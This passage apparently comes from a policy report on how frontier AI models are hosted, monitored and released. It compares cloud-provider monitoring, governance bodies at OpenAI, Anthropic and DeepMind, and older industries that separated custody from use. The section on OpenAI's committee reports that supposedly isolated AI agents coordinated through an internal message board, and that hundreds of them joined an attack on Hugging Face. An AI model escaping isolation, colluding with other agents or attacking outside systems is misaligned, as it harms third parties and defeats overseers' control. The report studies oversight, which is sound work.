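This gave customers back much of the confidentiality they had lost. It also prevents Anthropic from searching Bedrock traffic for attacks that run across several cloud companies, or studying the exact prompts that got past its filters. AWS could pass on a description of a new technique without naming the customer, but its reviewers would first have to recognise it. They need to know how jailbreaks work and how to tell a security researcher from a criminal, and much of that expertise is at the company that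 trained the model.

AWS monitors customers differently depending on whose models they use, and Anthropic still has some influence over the rules. AWS says that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, and it currently lists only the Fable models. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except a few with openly available weights, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag.

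Anthropic can more easily require AWS to conduct reviews than check whether they are any good. AWS earns money from the customers it monitors, and Anthropic cannot read the records to see what AWS's reviewers missed. Anthropic could open ordinary Bedrock accounts, send known attacks through them and see whether AWS reacts. An independent auditor working inside AWS could go further and check a sample of real cases without giving Anthropic customers' data.

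### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some businesses had used Claude with zero data retention, under which nobody stores a request or answer after the model has replied. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, had trouble accepting the new rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise that the company designed with more than 100 customers and Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

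The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. Warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the records.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, has a strong reason to act if a thief is using its account. If the bank's own managers were responsible for the misuse, the warning could go to them. Patterns of misuse across several customers would also be harder to find, because each customer would hold only its own records.

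Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so approved customers received a temporary exemption. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows them to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Real-time filters still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including for misuse. AWS will end the exemption on Bedrock on 31 December 2026 and will then keep these customers' traffic for up to 30 days too.

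In the meantime, the exemption removes the records that Anthropic considers necessary for catching slow attacks. Large regulated companies are unlikely to be attackers, which limits the danger. But Anthropic says some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A thief using an exempt company's login would still face the real-time filters and the company's own security, but nobody could search the earlier requests on Bedrock for a pattern.

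### Google's arrangement

Google Cloud also serves Claude. Under its rules in late August 2026, Google logged all requests and answers for the Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, ran automated checks on them, and let authorised employees assess flagged prompts. Customers had to allow Google to share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

When two companies monitor for attacks, one may catch an attack that the other misses, and Anthropic can compare Google's traffic with its own. This arrangement also makes customers' data less confidential. Google kept the logs in the region the customer had chosen, but did not encrypt them with the customer's own keys.

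Google is also a rival, because it trains the Gemini models. Its reviewers may see how customers use Claude, although Google promises not to train models on the logged data. A hosting company that trained no models of its own would not have this conflict, but few companies have enough computing power to serve a frontier model at scale, and several of them also train models.

### More copies to guard

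Each outside company that serves the model adds another copy of the weights for a thief to target. If four companies each had an independent 1% chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 3.9%. If one of the four had weaker security and a 5% chance, the total would rise to 7.8%, with most of the risk at that company.

A single company can also hold more and more copies of the weights. Bedrock's deployment accounts are separate for each Region, and Classmethod found Fable 5 in two Regions on 10 June and in five on 1 July. Five Regions under one security team may share a flaw that exposes them all, and each Region has its own machines to secure and technicians to guard against.

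AWS may well guard its copies better than a younger company guards the originals. That does not reduce the risk of theft while the originals exist, because a thief can choose the easier target. Outside serving would make theft harder only if the developer gave up some of its own copies, for example by leaving all public serving to one well-protected company. Anthropic has instead let other companies serve its models while continuing to run its own servers. It could use attestation to check which software another company's server runs on the weights, but not how well that company guards its building.

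### Deployment without custody

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched consulting ventures that set up models for use inside other businesses. This is deployment in the everyday sense, but it does not require a copy of the weights. Consultants can connect a model to a client's databases, write its instructions and train the client's staff while the developer or a cloud company runs it. In a related partnership with Anthropic, the technology services company Tata Consultancy Services is to build Claude-powered products for clients in finance, health care and the public sector.

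A consulting firm that works this way holds no copy of the weights, so it does not create another place to steal them from. It cannot withdraw the model from use everywhere, but it can limit what the model does for one client by choosing which data and tools to connect. Its staff may notice an AI agent exceeding its task when a reviewer at AWS would not, because the reviewer sees only the text of the requests and answers. The staff may not report it, however, since a firm that sells AI projects has little to gain from disclosing that one has gone wrong.

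## Have developers managed to put release decisions under separate control?

AI developers have tried several times to give people outside ordinary management a say over their models, with mixed results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed releases at least twice. But Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users before its joint board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Google refused to give DeepMind the legal independence it had sought for years. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors but cannot itself block a release.

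### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board

When one company trains a model and another builds products on it, the two can review the model together before anyone uses it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board for this in 2021, which Microsoft described in a paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff then prepared documents for the board on the model's risks and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests and sometimes of outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product and its filters. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process.

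In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they wrote that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without telling the users. Microsoft reportedly went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

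When *The New York Times* reported on the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. The company later corrected itself, saying that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft itself is therefore the source for the missing review, while the claim that OpenAI advised against the test comes from the *New Yorker* investigation. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the joint process can also be true, since the board could have reviewed the model later.

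OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft ran Bing. Once Microsoft had a working version of the model, it could show the model's answers to users without OpenAI's help. The board had to rely on Microsoft's staff to submit each deployment for review. A technical control, such as a key that unlocks the weights only after both companies have signed, would have made it harder to run the test without a review.

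The India test also shows why a release gate needs a precise definition of release. A product team may treat a small trial as research before the real launch, even though the model is already deployed to the people using the search engine.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, began negotiating over control before Google bought it in 2014. 9to5Google, summarising a profile in the magazine *1843*, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people in every kind of intellectual work, that DeepMind built.

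That power is very broad, but it applies only once someone decides that a system counts as AGI. Until then, the clause would give the board no say over ordinary releases. A company that wanted to keep control of a valuable model would have a strong incentive to say that it was not AGI yet.

Between 2015 and 2021 DeepMind's founders sought a more complete separation. They wanted the laboratory to become a "global interest company", a new kind of company with a duty to the wider public. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind is the fullest account of these talks. One plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independents. Either company would have needed the votes of two independents for a majority, so control would have depended largely on who chose them.

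Google ended its talks with DeepMind in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in April, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story by Parmy Olson that The Verge Today summarises. DeepMind's founders had suggested, among other things, a legal structure like that of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

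The account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the sale, and Olson relied on unnamed people familiar with the founders' plans. Google has not published the agreement. But the separation certainly never happened, because in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, says it produces both research breakthroughs and products, using Google's computing infrastructure. In late 2026 it is still part of Google and develops the Gemini models that Google sells. It has less formal independence than DeepMind had before the merger, and much less than the founders asked for.

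DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up control of a company it had already bought and was still funding. They had more bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused to sell. Afterward, they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the technology and the computers.

### The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI

Because OpenAI started as a nonprofit, public officials had leverage over it that they did not have over Google. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so its beneficiaries were everyone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in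 control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the Safety and Security Committee:

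- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, as well as any further information they get on safety and security.
- The committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
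- On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's board appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

The rule about shareholders removes one reason for directors to ignore harm to outsiders, but the directors still depend on the company's staff to estimate how likely that harm is.

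The committee has used its power, according to Kolter's sworn testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This makes the committee more than a formality, but a company will more readily accept two weeks of extra testing than the loss of a flagship product, and it is hard to tell whether the delays cost OpenAI much because the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long or why.

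### What the committee missed, or was not told

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. On the day Kolter testified, AI agents inside OpenAI began communicating through an internal message board, according to a later account by the company's researchers. The agents were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

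OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the activity. On 27 June they linked suspicious behaviour to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the evaluations three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive, but staff who do not understand the importance of a warning are unlikely to send it to the directors. To catch such problems early, a committee would need its own staff to read incident reports and talk to engineers.

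Because the breach happened before any release, the committee would have had to use its authority over development, which the attorneys general wrote into their conditions. A committee can review a release at a scheduled meeting, but someone may have to decide within minutes whether to keep an evaluation running.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company. All the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

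OpenAI could fix this without changing the agreements. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit any staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee therefore has a legal way to get a team of full-time investigators, though the careers of staff on loan from the company would still depend on it.

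The overlap between the two boards may explain why the nonprofit has not pressed harder. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director by late October but had not yet named one. During the summer it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, but this does not give the nonprofit a separate group of people to question the company's decisions.

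Some of the committee's powers also remain vague. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The term might cover only the launch of a new model, or it might also cover decisions about how to isolate a test or which customers can use a model with fewer safeguards. Not For Private Gain also points out that the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, still dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to require safety measures.

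### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic chose a more indirect form of control. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust elects and removes directors through a special class of stock called Class T. Trustees choose their own successors.

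Anthropic's timing was better than DeepMind's. It wrote the trust into its charter at the close of a funding round, so later investors knew about it before they invested. The company kept the trust when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust's power has no expiry date. Four of its five seats were filled at the time of the filing. The trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

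The same filing gave Anthropic's seven founders a different kind of control through a company they own together. The company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

| | The trust | The seven founders |
|---|---|---|
| Directors they elect | A majority | The rest |
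| Other shareholder votes | Generally none | 50.1% |
| Right to profits from their special share | None | None |
| When their special power ends | No fixed date | When fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days |

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for them that total about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion, so the founders own about 10%. If they keep their promise to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote through the special share.

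Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders. So if the founders were divided in a serious dispute over safety, investors would decide it. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so they could not decide it directly, but they would still have influence as suppliers of computing power.

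### Could the trust stop a release?

The trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. Anthropic's 2026 IPO filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found that the filing also gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove any employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

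Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous. They could urge their elected directors to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who would form a majority of the board. The new directors could then tell the chief executive to wait, or replace him. Each step takes time, and the new directors would have to learn about a complicated technical dispute during a crisis, so the trust is better suited to long disagreements about the company's direction than to stopping an imminent release.

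This slowness has some advantages, as the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman suggests. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she also thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic. Directors the trust appointed could still dismiss a popular chief executive, and staff could still threaten to leave.

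For now, the founders have most of the day-to-day influence. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Because the trust, which was meant to make the board more independent, elects a majority of directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The usual rules would have kept her off it because she is an executive.

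The board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026. If Anthropic gave this committee the power to refuse a release, the trust could influence release decisions much faster.

No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees would use their power against management. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay its next large training run, but the chief executive announced the decision himself. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept one, but not of how the trustees would act if the leaders refused, which is when the trust matters most.

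### Who could abolish the trust?

Critics raised this problem long before the company went public. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how easily. Anthropic's own 2023 description of the trust supports part of the criticism. The company wrote that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power.

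The lawyers who drafted the arrangement presented it as an experiment, an attempt to "fine-tune" corporate governance, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A provision for correcting mistakes makes sense in an experiment, since trustees with permanent, unchecked power could also behave badly. But investors could use the same provision to remove the trust when it becomes inconvenient.

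The founders' special share changes this risk by limiting ordinary shareholders to 49.9% of the vote. They could not win a vote that includes the founders' share unless the founders joined them or disagreed among themselves. This protects the trust from outside investors, but it also makes the trust depend more on the people it is supposed to oversee. If abolishing the trust took 50% of all votes, the founders could do it alone. If it took 75%, they would also need about half of the ordinary shareholders' votes.

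The balance will change again once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. Anthropic's board will then be divided into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so an investor would have to win more than one election to take over the seats that shareholders elect. Under the filing, the trust's own share could also disappear or pass to someone else. Directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public purpose, but they would decide what it required.

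### How the four compare

| Body | Who chooses its members? | What does it learn without asking? | Can it stop a release? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | What the companies' staff submit for review | Only if both companies comply | The two companies |
| DeepMind's proposed board | DeepMind and Alphabet would each have had three seats, beside three independents | Not known | It never came into being | Google ended the talks |
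| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | What the company's directors regularly receive | Yes | The nonprofit's board, but this would break its agreement with California |
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | Notice of certain major changes to the company | Not directly, but it can replace most of the directors | A large majority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

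OpenAI's committee has the strongest power over a single release. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management, because they have no financial interest in the company and do not sit on its board. Ideally, the members of the body that controls releases would have no other role in the company and could block the release of a particular model. OpenAI could move closer to this by adding more people to its nonprofit's board who do not sit on the company's board. Anthropic could give its safety and risk committee a veto over releases that only the trust could overturn.

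None of the three bodies that developers set up is sure to get the information it needs. Microsoft's staff did not bring the India test to the joint board in advance. Kolter hears what the company's directors hear, which may leave out early signs of trouble. Anthropic must notify its trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the business, but releasing a new model with a dangerous fault might not count as one. The directors the trustees elect will see more, though their duties to the company may limit what they can pass on. Embedded assessors could help at both OpenAI and Anthropic if they reported directly to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees as well as to management.

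California's attorney general can also enforce OpenAI's arrangement from outside the company. OpenAI must give him advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to weaken its own right to appoint directors. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. These terms may soon matter, because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or earlier, and new investors may want more say over the board. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office signed the agreement, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, so the company has reason to expect him to enforce the agreement.

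## What have other dangerous or conflicted industries gained from separation?

Governments have separated custody from use, or oversight from promotion, in several older industries. Five cases have long public records: nuclear weapons, nuclear power and offshore drilling in the United States, British banking, and the safekeeping of investors' assets. Separation worked best where the custodian could count what it held, and worst where a new agency kept its predecessor's staff and habits.

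### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of developing, making and keeping all American nuclear weapons. The armed forces would have to use the weapons in a war but could not hold them unless the president ordered a transfer. Supporters of the law feared that military control would bring a thoughtless arms race and weaken democracy, according to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012).

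The AEC also had technical reasons for keeping custody of the weapons. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the early bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and his scientists learned how to improve the designs by inspecting the stockpile. The military replied that troops could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, and that splitting one function between two organizations risked confusion in a crisis. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military, and Truman refused.

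At first the weapon's design helped keep custody separate. A bomb needed both a non-nuclear assembly and a removable capsule of nuclear material to work. From 1950 the military could keep assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States. Over the next 17 years, presidents gave the military custody of the rest in small steps. The Pentagon's official *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) records these steps in detail.

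| Year | Change in custody |
|---|---|
| 1950 | The military receives non-nuclear assemblies for training and for overseas bases |
| 1951 | Truman sends a small number of nuclear capsules to Guam under Air Force custody |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower approves capsules to match the assemblies on carriers and at bases under full American control |
| 1955 | The AEC keeps custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, even at military bases |
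| 1956 | Commanders of bases and ships become the AEC's custodians for those weapons |
| 1959 | The military gets custody of every weapon at its bases and on its ships, about 82% of the stockpile |
| 1967 | The AEC gives up the rest |

The 1956 change left little of the separation except its legal form. The AEC had put civilian custodians on ships and at bomber bases, but this proved impractical, so it appointed the commanding officers as custodians instead. This made the officers who would send the bombs into battle responsible for guarding them on behalf of the AEC, which was supposed to keep the bombs from those officers.

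The AEC had depended on the military long before that. Around 1950, it had 11 employees at one storage site, Baker, alongside about 500 military personnel who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. The AEC supervised the technical work but had too few staff to do it alone. At least one of its commissioners thought AEC custody was "an empty concept".

Separate custody cost little. By 1966 the AEC held only about 1,800 weapons, some 6% of the stockpile, at eight military sites. Giving them up would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year, or about $163 per weapon. Delay was a bigger problem. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in transferring weapons to the military. If a crew loaded a large bomb before the president authorised the transfer, they had to unload it again to insert the capsule. By the 1960s some missiles and bombers had to be ready within minutes,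 and the AEC accepted that keeping custody of the weapons mounted on them would weaken the country's defences.

Changes in weapon design also made separation harder. Later weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside, so civilians no longer had a separate capsule to hold. Wellerstein doubts that technology forced the change, because designers could have kept the parts separable if the government had still cared most about civilian custody.

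The government replaced some of this protection with controls on the weapon itself. In Europe, American troops had custody of weapons meant for allied forces, and the rule was that nobody should be able to get one without permission except by force. For a Nike Hercules air defence missile, the troops kept the motor igniters and the plug that armed the warhead, and they controlled the firing console. But some allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs already attached. After touring Europe in 1960, a congressional subcommittee led by Chet Holifield doubted that this still counted as American possession. It recommended permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In 1965 a presidential directive called for the locks on American nuclear weapons across continental Europe, including those for American forces.

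Nobody has used a nuclear weapon without authority, either while the AEC had custody or since 1967, so the record can't show how much civilian custody reduced the risk. Civilian custody did not limit the number of weapons. Wellerstein puts the stockpile at around 1,000 bombs in 1953, nearly all in the AEC's hands, and about 18,000 in 1961, when the military held 90%. He suspects that without civilian custody in the early years, American leaders might have treated the bomb more casually, with disastrous results in Europe or Asia. This is counterfactual but plausible, since Truman's refusal in 1948 came during a crisis in which some officers wanted the weapons close at hand.

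### Nuclear power

The AEC had a second conflict of interest from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to promote the new industry and protect the public from it while continuing to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, by the NRC's historian (Walker 2000), describes these functions as in many respects inseparable and incompatible.

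The conflict appeared as early as 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway. It could argue that the permit did not allow the plant to operate, and that the remaining questions could wait. But by the time a plant applied to operate, its owners had spent a great deal of money on it, which made the application harder to refuse.

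In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to hide from the public the failure of small-scale tests of emergency cooling, the system meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. It even withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Utilities were short of power and wanted faster licences, and the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had doubts about the interim rules. The hearings that followed took 135 days, and the AEC lost much of the credibility it had been trying to protect.

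Critics said the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not be trusted to regulate nuclear power while also promoting it. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development. The reform was also meant to create an agency that could concentrate on licensing, and presumably do it faster, which Nixon had asked for after the Arab oil embargo.

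The new arrangement removed one source of pressure on safety decisions. Under the AEC, the commissioners who made the final decisions on safety were also responsible for the industry's growth. Walker finds that the NRC's safety judgements were harder for promoters to override. The NRC itself goes further, saying that the United States led the way in ensuring credible oversight of nuclear power by separating the two roles (NRC 2014).

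The split's first severe test came four years later, on 28 March 1979, when a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration. One serving NRC commissioner still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

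Several of the problems had nothing to do with a duty to promote nuclear power. Shortly before the accident, the main inspector for the damaged reactor completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. In 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had also interrupted emergency cooling. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to get colleagues to take the incident seriously, then went directly to two commissioners. They thought it worth exploring, but the meeting took place only a week before the Three Mile Island accident. Separating the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power had not given it a good way to learn from near misses.

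The staff also stayed largely the same. Nearly 2,000 of the AEC's regulatory employees moved to the NRC, bringing useful expertise and the assumptions they had learned at the old agency.

After the accident, the NRC put at least two resident inspectors at every plant site, tightened the training and licensing of operators, and set up an office to study reports from working reactors. The industry founded its own body to inspect plants and share lessons. Because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can say how much of the later safety improvement came from the 1974 split. The split probably helped by giving the NRC one clear purpose to be judged against, but it took an accident to change how the agency worked.

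The drawbacks of the split are just as hard to isolate. American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Strict licensing was one reason, but demand for electricity had slowed, construction had become expensive, and the public had lost confidence. Licensing had also been slowing before the split.

The NRC's independence has needed defending ever since. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its licensing rules to make decisions faster and more consistent. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports the aim of the new rules but warns that they must not damage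 public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. The leases brought in billions of dollars a year, so the agency had a reason to keep the drilling going. It was also short of staff, with about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The department's inspector general found that one inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

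On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. While the well was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three. One body collects revenue, another handles leasing and planning, and the third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, writes and enforces safety rules.

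A presidential commission on the spill agreed in January 2011 that revenue had taken priority over safety at the old agency. It recommended going further than Salazar had, by creating an independent safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, so that a secretary who wanted more drilling could not easily replace the director. The safety bureau instead reports to the same secretary as the leasing bureau.

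The split also added work. One bureau now approves an oil company's exploration plan and another approves its drilling permit, and the two bureaus have to share data and specialists.

No spill on that scale has happened in American waters since, but this is weak evidence that separation worked. The previous blowout to cause a comparable national outcry was off Santa Barbara in 1969, about 40 years earlier. If such disasters happened once every 40 years on average, there would be a 67% chance of going 16 years without one even if nothing had improved. Other changes could also explain the record. The government stopped deepwater drilling for several months and tightened the rules on well design and blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. Oil companies built equipment to cap a leaking well. BP's costs passed $60 billion, which gave every other company a strong reason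 to be careful.

Evidence about the new bureau's own work is less encouraging. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring had not fixed the bureau's long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau still used policies from before the disaster for some of this work.

A secretary's order created the separation, so a later secretary can reverse it with another order. In 2017, the department considered recombining the leasing and safety bureaus. The nuclear split is harder to undo because Congress wrote it into law.

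### British banking

Ring-fencing means placing an activity in a legally separate subsidiary to protect it from trouble elsewhere in the group. During the 2008 financial crisis, the British government rescued whole banking groups, partly because it could not let ordinary deposits and payments fail along with the groups' riskier business. An independent commission led by the economist John Vickers proposed ring-fencing these services in 2011, Parliament passed legislation in 2013, and the rules took effect in January 2019.

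The UK's ring-fencing rules originally applied to banking groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, mainly from individuals and small businesses. The ring-fenced bank takes those deposits and may make ordinary loans, but other parts of the group must do most trading and investment banking. The bank must deal with the group's other companies on the same terms as with outside companies. It has its own capital and its own board with independent directors, but the same shareholders still own the whole group.

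The Vickers commission estimated that its whole package, which also required banks to hold more capital, would cost them £4 billion to £7 billion a year. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott of the Bank of England found in 2020 that the affected banking groups moved money into mortgages because they could no longer use retail deposits to fund investment banking. Households could borrow more cheaply, but large companies got less credit from these groups, and smaller banks competing with them in the mortgage market took more risks.

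No ring-fenced bank has failed, so ring-fencing has not yet been needed for its main purpose. Banks now also hold more capital, undergo regular stress tests, and must plan for how the authorities could wind them up without public money. Any of these could explain why British banks came through the pandemic in good condition. An independent review chaired by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that ring-fencing was still useful but that its benefits would probably shrink as the arrangements for winding up banks matured.

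Ring-fencing can also obstruct a rescue. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the British arm of the failing Silicon Valley Bank for £1, and the government had to exempt the purchase from some of the ring-fencing rules.

In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted groups that do little trading. Two months later the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked for the regime to be abolished, arguing that it tied up money they could lend. Barclays did not join them, although it has the largest investment bank of the British groups and so might seem to have the most to gain. The Treasury announced another review that July. Protection against rare disasters is hard to defend during quiet years because annual reports show its costs but not its benefits.

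### Customers' assets and the failure of FTX

Anyone who manages other people's money can steal it or gamble with it. Many financial rules therefore separate the person who decides what to buy from the firm that holds the assets. In the United States, an investment adviser with control over clients' money or securities must generally keep them with a qualified custodian, such as a bank, which sends statements directly to the clients. Stockbrokers may hold customers' securities themselves but must keep them apart from the firm's own and count them at least once a quarter.

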